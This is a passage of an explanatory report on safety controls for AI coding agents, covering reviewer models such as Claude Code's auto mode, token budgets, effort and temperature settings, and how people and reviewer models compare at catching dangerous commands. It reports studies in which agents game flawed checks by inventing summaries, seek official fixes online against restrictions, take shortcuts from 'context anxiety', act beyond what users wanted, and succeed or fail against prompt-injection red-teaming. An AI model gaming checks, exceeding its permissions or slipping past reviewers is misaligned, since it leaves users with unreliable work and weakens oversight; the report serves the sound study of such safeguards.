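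Users can read and change the rules. One command prints Anthropic's defaults, and users can add hard denials, clearable blocks, exceptions and a list of trusted services in plain language. Claude Code ignores such entries in a project's own settings files, so that downloaded code cannot loosen the rules. Users who replace the defaults no longer receive Anthropic's later changes to them, which avoids unexpected changes but means they have to update their own list as new risks appear. Outsiders can inspect Codex more fully because OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy with the product's source code. *Ajar* had to test auto mode from inside Claude Code because Anthropic has not released Claude Code's source code.

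Customers can also set limits that do not depend on the reviewer's judgement. Vorwerck reports that Nuro's engineers use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, including recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. The software company Gusto sends its agents' calls to outside tools through a separate checkpoint with narrow permissions. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages to other people.

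Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode for such work and checks each tool call. Auto mode is now the default, so users have to remember to switch. For commands that a team can identify in advance, an ask rule is more dependable because it triggers an approval prompt even in auto mode.

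## The case for letting the agent pace itself: effort and advisory budgets

A spending cap can only interrupt an agent, sometimes at a bad moment. Supporters of self-pacing would tell the agent its budget at the start so that it can plan. An agent checking a program for security problems could read every file while it has plenty of tokens. When tokens run low, it could skip the minor files, confirm its most serious finding and write the report. If the budget clearly would not cover the task, the agent could ask the user for a larger budget or a narrower task before changing anything.

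The argument for letting an agent pace itself is that the model has information the harness lacks. A harness can count tokens, but it has no measure of whether the next file matters. The model has the record of the work so far, so it can better choose when to stop.

### A countdown that the model receives

Anthropic introduced task budgets as a public beta alongside Claude Opus 4.7. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and Anthropic's servers insert a marker into the conversation showing how many remain. Reasoning, tool calls, tool results and written answers all count toward the total, but each token counts only once, even if the harness resends it.

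Anthropic illustrates this with an agent that has 100,000 tokens to audit a code repository. The model generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a tool call. The harness returns 2,800 tokens of results, and the model generates another 4,000. Finally, the harness returns 1,200 tokens from a second tool, and the model writes a 6,000-token report.

| Request | Input tokens sent | Tokens counted against the budget | Budget remaining |
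|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 20 | 5,000 | About 95,000 |
| 2 | About 7,800 | 6,800 | About 88,200 |
| 3 | About 13,000 | 7,200 | About 81,000 |

The harness sends about 20,800 input tokens in total and the model generates 15,000, but the budget falls by only 19,000. The gap widens in longer runs: in the earlier 100-step example, the harness sends 10.1 million input tokens, but a task budget would count only about 200,000 tokens. A task budget therefore measures new work much better than it measures cost.

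A new message from the user starts a fresh budget, unless it carries tool results, in which case the current budget continues. A user who types "Continue" after the agent has run out therefore gives it a new budget, although the countdown currently still subtracts any earlier history left in the conversation. If Anthropic's servers summarise the conversation partway through a task, the tokens already used still count against the budget.

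If the developer's own software writes the summary, however, the server has no record of how much of the budget the deleted messages used. The developer has to send the remaining budget with each later request, or the countdown returns to the full total. A harness that summarises often and omits this figure could keep an agent running for a long time without the countdown ever getting close to zero.

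The model may exceed this advisory budget, and the enforced output maximum that Anthropic recommends alongside it can allow far more tokens. Anthropic's sample code sets a budget of 64,000 tokens and an output maximum of 128,000. Because the maximum applies to each response separately, one response could use twice the budget, and a run of 25 requests could use up to 3.2 million output tokens, or 50 times the budget, unless a spending cap stopped it first.

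Task budgets are also unavailable in Claude Code and in Anthropic's hosted agent service, so only developers who build their own harness can use them.

### Effort and the depth of each step

Effort guides the depth of each step, while a task budget guides total work. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from low to max. Most of the company's models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Effort is also advisory, so a model set to low still reasons about difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level.

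Effort affects everything the model generates, so lowering it also produces fewer and shorter tool calls, which can mean an agent runs fewer checks. Anthropic warns that at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when its instructions are long. The AI company FutureSearch found that Claude Opus 4.6 effectively ignored its standing instructions in tests at low effort, and that medium effort fixed the problem. A developer who lowers effort to save money may therefore weaken any safety rule that exists only as an instruction.

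The distinction between depth and total work is only approximate, because effort also changes how many steps an agent takes. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort levels on four benchmarks. On coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, raising the effort increased the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning.

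The extra spending sometimes did not improve results. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, the model solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. They ran each task only once per level, and a follow-up with repeated runs suggests chance can produce reversals at about this rate. The result is therefore poor evidence that the extra effort does harm, but it gives no reason to pay for the highest level by default.

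A better policy was to start at the lowest effort level and move to the highest only if the answer failed a correctness check. This matched or beat constant top effort on every benchmark and cost less for most of the proprietary models. The models could not reliably choose the right level from the task description. This weakens the case for self-pacing, since the decision went better when it depended on an outside check.

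### Whether agents spend better when they know their budget

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They gave web-research agents two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages, with an enforced limit on calls to each. Some agents also received a running count of calls used and remaining. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

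| Agent receives the count | Calls allowed per tool | Searches made | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

Without the count, the agent made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100. With the count and a limit of ten calls per tool, it did as well as it did without the count and a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less. The count helped the agent use its allowance better, but at the same ten-call limit, the agent spent more with the count than without it.

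With 100 calls allowed, agents shown the count were more accurate in all nine combinations of three models and three search benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are within the variation between runs. These agents also received short advice on how to behave at different budget levels, which may account for part of the improvement.

To plan, a model needs to know how many tokens are left and how many the task still requires, but a countdown shows only the first. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate the second. They recorded complete runs by five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repair and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time, told it what it had used so far, and asked it to give a range for what it still needed or declare the task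 impossible.

In every environment, every model underestimated how much more it would need more often than it overestimated it. In software repair, the model's predicted range contained the true figure only 6.5% to 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. In runs that eventually failed, models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly recognised failure only in the last fifth of the run, when there was little left to save. For warehouse costs, multiplying average spending per turn by the number of turns often predicted the total about as well as the model did, and a harness can do that calculation without the model.

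Even late warnings could have saved tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that if software had ended each run the first time the model declared the task impossible, it would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, 64%, but it also wrongly declared tasks impossible most often, in 6.6% of its estimates during successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 would have saved 28% and was wrong in 2.2% of its estimates during successful runs.

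Training can improve these estimates, though mainly the simpler kind. After training on the puzzle, a small Qwen model predicted whether a run would succeed with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%, but its ranges still missed the true figure more than half the time. Models trained on one task kept only 17–36% of their score on another. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes training in which the agent must state how many tokens each step will use before taking it, then receives the actual number and the amount left.

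Poor pacing can worsen an agent's results. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts, and the harness stopped 21 runs that used up the budget. When the researchers repeated those runs without the cut-off, some agents did substantially better, although most of the weak results had other causes.

Information about limits can also make an agent perform worse. When the software company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of context window, the maximum length of conversation it can process. It did this even with plenty of room left, because it consistently underestimated the remaining space. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) calls this "context anxiety". The company's most effective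 remedy was to give the model a window of 1 million tokens but cap actual use at 200,000, so that the model could not pace itself against the real limit. An accurate countdown might correct the underestimate, but the model might still take shortcuts as the remaining space shrank.

### Whether more reasoning makes agents safer

An agent that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that an action is dangerous. The best evidence comes from tests of refusals. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to piece together a harmful request from fragments scattered through a long text. They responded safely 27.0% of the time at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the decision to refuse or comply is already strongly present at the start of the reasoning, and that later reasoning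 often has little influence on it. The results may differ because the requests do, since extra reasoning helps more when a model must combine fragments before it can recognize the harm.

Refusing a request is also different from acting well during a task, and the results on the latter are less encouraging. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight tasks with flaws that let them score well by doing something the user would not want. In one, the article file was empty, and an agent could pass the automatic check by inventing a summary. All six models with adjustable effort exploited the flaws more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one task where more effort made this less frequent. The two Claude models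 exploited the flaws at least as often with reasoning switched off as at high effort. Training had a clearer effect. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reasoning training exploited the flaws 32–170% more often.

Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect in one model. In their coding benchmark, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, it still tried to find the answer online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high. The restrictions blocked these attempts, which is a good reason to put a fixed boundary around a high-effort agent. Looking up an answer is harmless in much ordinary programming, so these figures measure a change of strategy more than a rate of dangerous actions.

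More effort did little to stop unnecessary actions. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a test in which the user reported a bug that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling the agent that it was allowed to make no change helped more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found that an explicit option to give up substantially reduced exploitation but did not end it. Both results support one part of the case for self-pacing, which is that an agent is more likely to stop at the right time if its instructions treat stopping as acceptable.

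Reasoning also takes time, during which the situation can change. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models navigating in real time. Raising effort above the default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode, while task success rose only from 94.1% to 94.8%. Several models made more progress per decision at higher effort, but the longer wait between decisions outweighed the benefit. A coding agent working on files that nobody else is editing does not have this problem.

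*Risky-Bench* (2026) compared agents under attack with explicit reasoning switched on and off, and found that the effect depended on the model and on where the hostile content came from. Reasoning made all the models more vulnerable to hostile content in tool results. When the content was in the agent's stored memory, reasoning lowered the attack success rate by 8 percentage points for one model and raised it by 6–26 points for Qwen-Plus. The researchers suggest that some models use the extra reasoning to question what they read, while others use it to justify acting on it.

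Long runs are also harder to predict. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error came from inconsistency between repeated attempts rather than from making the same mistake each time. That share rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even on the same task. A larger reasoning budget reduced the share, but natural variation in length increased it by more. A team that tests an agent once on a long task may therefore learn little about how it will fail next time.

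None of these experiments tests whether a visible token budget changes how often an agent takes unsafe actions. They vary the amount of reasoning, while the budget studies measure accuracy, cost and the quality of estimates.

### A limit that depends on the agent

The obvious objection to self-pacing is that a limit isn't guaranteed to hold if the agent has to enforce it on itself. An advisory budget is also likely to fail in the runs where it matters most. An agent stuck in a runaway loop has already misjudged its progress, and the optimism that Lin and colleagues measured would make it more likely to continue. An agent that follows a planted instruction to do something harmful may also follow one to ignore its budget.

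Supporters can accept this and still want an advisory budget, because it improves ordinary runs by letting the agent finish with a usable report, while an enforced cap protects the owner in the rare run where the agent does not stop. If the cap is set somewhat above the advisory budget, most runs should end before reaching it. Liu and colleagues' experiment used both kinds of limit, since the agents could see their remaining calls and the software stopped them when they ran out.

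Quality and safety are harder to separate when an agent skips a check to save tokens. A coding agent that skips the final tests because its budget is low may hand over a bug that neither the budget nor the cap will catch. Developers can have the harness run those tests before it accepts the result, so that testing doesn't depend on the agent's choice.

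## Does a lower temperature make an agent safer?

Temperature changes how random a model's output is, whereas effort and advisory budgets change how much it generates before it acts. Two opposing arguments about low temperature follow from the formula for temperature. Supporters argue that a low temperature makes an agent's behaviour repeatable and its rare mistakes rarer. Sceptics reply that it only makes the model's most probable choice more likely, whether that choice is good or bad.

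### How temperature changes the odds

Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a score, z. Software then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose there are only three options, with scores of 2, 1 and −1. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the third option has a probability of 0.37/10.48, or 3.5%. At T = 0.5, the division doubles each score before the software takes the exponential, and the third option's probability falls to 0.22%.

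| Option | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 54.7% | 70.5% | 87.9% |
| Second | 1 | 33.1% | 25.9% | 11.9% |
| Third | −1 | 12.2% | 3.5% | 0.22% |

Temperature changes how much more likely one option is than another, but not their order. Option i is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T) times as likely as option j, so halving the temperature squares that ratio. The first option is 20 times as likely as the third at T = 1 and about 400 times as likely at T = 0.5.

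Suppose the third option is harmful and the agent faces the same choice 50 times. The chance that it takes that option at least once is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is about 83% at T = 1 and 10% at T = 0.5. A modest change in temperature can therefore make a rare mistake much less likely over a long run.

However, if the harmful option is the first one, the same change raises its probability from 70.5% to 87.9%. For example, when a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the model's most likely interpretation may include the branches on the shared server. A lower temperature would then make the agent delete them more often. If the second option is to ask the user which branches to delete, the probability of asking falls from 25.9% to 11.9%.

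A low temperature could also prolong a runaway loop. Suppose the first option is to repeat a command that has just failed. With the probabilities above, the agent has an 83% chance of trying something else within five steps at T = 1, but only a 48% chance at T = 0.5.

### What the example simplifies

A command usually consists of several tokens, and there may be many ways to write the same command. This can make a low temperature riskier than the three-option example suggests. For example, an agent might be able to begin a safe action with any of three tokens, each with a probability of 20%, and a harmful action with only one token, with a probability of 40%. At T = 1, the agent chooses a safe action 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, the harmful action becomes more likely, at 57%. At T = 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the agent chooses the harmful action every time,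 up from 40% of the time at T = 1.

The steps of a run are not independent either. An unlikely token affects everything the model generates after it, so one slip can lead to several more. But the next tool result may also lead the agent to correct the slip. For example, when a command fails, the error message becomes part of the model's input and may lower the score for repeating the command.

Developers can combine temperature with settings that remove unlikely tokens. Top_k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the three-option example at T = 1, a top_p of 0.95 would remove the third option, because the probabilities of the first two add up to 96.5%. Like a lower temperature, these settings protect only against unlikely choices.

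### Evidence from refusals

Whether a lower temperature helps therefore depends on how often a model's most likely choice is harmful. Three studies provide indirect evidence by testing how models answer harmful requests in chat.

The most detailed study, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model then labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the five answers at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

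| Temperature | Average | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These results support the claim that a low temperature makes behaviour more repeatable, but not that it makes models safer. The models complied least often at the highest temperature, in 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some of those answers may have been too incoherent to help anyone, in which case the low figure doesn't reflect better judgement. Many of the changes were mild, between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of requests whose 20 answers varied fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

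The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. Answers to requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable, while answers to the 15 requests about self-harm were almost entirely consistent. Larsen recommends lower temperatures where safety is critical. This is sensible for developers who want predictable refusals, but the data do not show that lower temperatures would reduce the number of harmful answers.

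Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that the effect of temperature depended on the model. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary questions and answers with no harmful examples, then tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models fulfilled more of the requests on average at 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

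Even the Llama result is uncertain. The researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices), and the ranges of results at the two temperatures overlapped considerably. If they had trained only one model, they might have concluded that temperature made no difference or had the opposite effect. The further training itself had a clearer effect, substantially increasing harmfulness in every case.

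Much higher temperatures weaken refusals more clearly. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took requests that seven open models had refused at a temperature of 0 and sent them again at 2.0. The models still refused 91.9% of the time on average. But within ten attempts, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model and the set of requests, received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

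Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep these refusals while using a high temperature for other answers. Their software first generates the beginning of an answer at a temperature of 0. If this looks like a refusal, the software completes and returns it. Otherwise, it discards the beginning and generates a new answer at the high temperature. The method preserved 98.3% of the refusals and added only 2–4% to the typical response time for other requests.

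However, the comparison favours low temperatures because it includes only requests that the models had refused at temperature 0, so any change in those answers can only count as a loss of safety. It leaves out requests that a model answered at 0 but might have refused at a higher temperature, and the method does nothing to prevent harmful answers to them.

### From refusals to actions

Temperature may affect an agent's actions differently from how it affects a model's refusals. Models often settle on a refusal very early. Howard and colleagues used a model's internal state before it generated the first token to predict almost perfectly whether it would refuse. In one Qwen model, 87 of 91 refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark began with the same words. But an agent may reach a dangerous action through a long series of reasonable-looking steps, with no single point at which it decides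 whether to refuse.

If random token choices cause much of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured in long agent runs, a lower temperature could make those runs more reliable. But it would not correct systematic errors, such as the overoptimistic token estimates in Lin and colleagues' tests.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical runs

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software instead chooses the highest-scoring token every time, which is known as greedy decoding. In theory, the same input then always produces the same output.

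In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request even at a temperature of 0. Larsen compared five answers to each request from two models at that setting. All five were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

Larsen thinks the likely cause is how graphics processors round numbers when they handle many requests together. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer kept only three significant digits, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 would equal 1.00 when added from left to right, but 1.01 if the computer added the two small numbers first. Such differences are normally harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

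Some of the apparent instability came from the judge rather than the model. For nine requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times, but the judge labeled those identical answers differently. These requests account for at least nine of the 81 label changes Larsen counted for that model at a temperature of 0. A team that uses a model to score its agent's runs should therefore check whether the scoring model gives the same run the same score each time.

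An agent's behavior can also vary because its environment differs between runs. A web page may change, a test may time out, or another program may edit a file. Even a model that always gives the same output for the same input would then receive different input and could act differently.

### Why one test at one temperature misleads

Larsen compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict of five answers at the same temperature. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Taking the majority of three answers at 1.0 raised agreement to 94.8%. Larsen therefore recommends collecting more answers at higher temperatures.

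Teams should test an agent at the temperature they will use in deployment, because results from tests at 0 apply only to an agent that runs at 0. In the three-option example, the agent would never choose the third option at 0, however often the team repeated the test, but it would choose that option 3.5% of the time when deployed at T = 1.

Teams also need many runs to find rare failures. If runs are independent, an agent that causes harm in 1% of them has a 37% chance of completing 100 test runs without an incident. A team would need about 300 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Repeating one task at a temperature of 0 is a poor way to collect this evidence because the runs may be nearly identical. Varying the tasks would provide more information.

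### How providers have withdrawn the setting

Developers can no longer choose the temperature for many recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that option, so developers cannot adjust the temperature on either. Some of OpenAI's other models offer it, but turning off reasoning changes far more than the randomness of the output, including how many steps an agent takes.

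Anthropic began to reject non-default values with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *API versions*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 removes temperature, top_p and top_k, and a request that includes any of them returns an error on every model. New releases of Anthropic's software development kits use this version by default, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A developer who updates the kit could therefore start to get errors from an older model that previously accepted a temperature setting, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

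| Model and route | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI does not support it |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI does not support it while reasoning is on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Anthropic returns an error |
| Any Claude model through Anthropic's October 2026 interface | Anthropic returns an error, even for the default value |
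| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | OpenRouter ignores it |
| Open models that developers run themselves | It takes effect if their software supports it |

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. A team could set the temperature to 0, record that value in its test report and never learn that the model ran at its default temperature. LiteLLM also makes a gateway between developers and providers, and it says older versions pass the temperature on to GPT-6 Astra, causing OpenAI to reject the request.

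The change has also affected safety software. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which checks what goes into and comes out of a model, used a temperature of 0.001 to make its checks consistent. Pouyanpi (2025) explains in *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* that the checks failed on OpenAI's o1, o3 and most GPT-5 models, which accept only a temperature of 1. NeMo Guardrails stopped sending the setting to those models, so the checks can now run, but without the low temperature their developers had chosen.

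### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would need a model whose temperature researchers can control, such as an open model they run themselves. They could give an agent several hundred varied tasks in a sandbox, each with an opportunity to do harm, such as deleting files it wasn't asked to delete. The agent would attempt each task many times at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and the researchers would restore the same files before every run. They would count harmful actions, requests for clarification, repeated tool calls and completed tasks.

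Evaluators should report results for each task as well as the average. Suppose an agent causes harm in 5% of runs on nine tasks and in 60% of runs on a tenth, for an average of 10.5%. If lowering the temperature to 0 eliminated the harm on the first nine tasks but made it certain on the tenth, the average would fall only to 10%. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that temperature hardly mattered, although it had changed the rate of harm on every task.

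The researchers would need one set of runs to identify tasks where harm is rare or common, and a separate set to measure the effect of temperature. Otherwise, tasks that looked unusually dangerous by chance would seem to improve when the researchers ran them again. They could also stop some runs just before a risky decision and generate the next action hundreds of times at each temperature. Comparing these results with complete runs would show how much of the effect comes from the decision and how much from earlier steps.

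The experiment would need roughly 4,700 independent runs at each temperature to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful runs from 1% to 0.5%. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Tasks with a greater risk of harm would require fewer runs, but researchers would learn less from them about the rare mistakes that a low temperature is supposed to prevent.

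## Who catches more dangerous actions, people or reviewer models?

Temperature affects which actions an agent proposes, but the person or reviewer model checking them determines whether dangerous ones go ahead. Most of the evidence comparing people and reviewer models comes from Anthropic. It published a study in August 2026 to support its decision to make auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer model, the default.

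### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

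The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
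| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be chance. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

One reason is that people and the model tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses. Some commands may have looked less dangerous than others to both the testers and the model.

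Who has the final say matters much more. If the harness asked the user whether to run each command that auto mode blocked, users who behaved like these testers would let 800 of the 937 through, leaving 137 stopped. A prompt that explained the reviewer's objection would probably get more attention, but the trial did not include one. Claude Code returns to approval prompts after repeated blocks, so it relies on users being more careful at that point than the testers were.

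Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But approval fatigue within a session explains only part of the result, since testers refused few dangerous commands even at the start. Some may have become used to approving prompts in earlier work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting.

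### False alarms

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The August study gives no false-alarm rate for the trial. The nearest figures come from Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post about an earlier version of auto mode. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 real actions, the true miss rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

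These rates partly reflect Anthropic's decision to accept more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real overreaching actions.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. At the March rates, auto mode would block about eight of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. After a mistaken block, the agent would usually only have to try again, but a person who received the same 48 alarms might soon start to dismiss them.

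OpenAI's Auto-review has similar error rates. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. Across all attack categories, including deletions and data tampering, it denied 90.2% of the prompt injections, but Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. They did not compare Auto-review with people.

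### Approvals and harm in real use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. Anthropic acknowledges that nearly all prompts concern harmless commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently do push back when they have a real decision to make. But they may reject a plan because it is poorly designed, so the figure does not show how often they would notice a danger in one.

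Anthropic reports that 62% of users had also turned off some or all approval prompts, either by using bypass mode or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. But incident reports do not cover harm that users prevented by refusing an action, so they cannot show how often approval works.

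Anthropic compared actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had a lower rate of such harm at every severity level tested.

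These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so auto mode could have the lower percentage and still have more sessions with serious harm. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions. Anthropic does not give the numbers needed to rule this out.

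Users also chose their own mode. If some followed the company's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves, the manual group would have had more of the riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

The grading could also favour auto mode. Like the classifier, the grading model had to judge what the user had asked for. If it shared the classifier's tendency to assume consent, it would have counted some of auto mode's failures as requested actions. Human graders who did not know which mode each session used could have checked for this.

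### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It sent Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo retested the classifier, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

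The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the unseen set is the better test. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of the set, it would now miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot's methods and lessons but gives no miss rates. One lesson concerns what it means for a user to authorise an action, which is also the question the classifier most often got wrong in March.

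Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, using attacks that were developed against an older Claude model and withheld from Anthropic.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
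| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the zero result is little evidence of how well the reviewer works. Auto-review made a much larger measurable difference, cutting the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. The agent, reviewer and effort setting all differed between the companies, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. No person approved actions in this test, so it doesn't directly show whether people or models review better.

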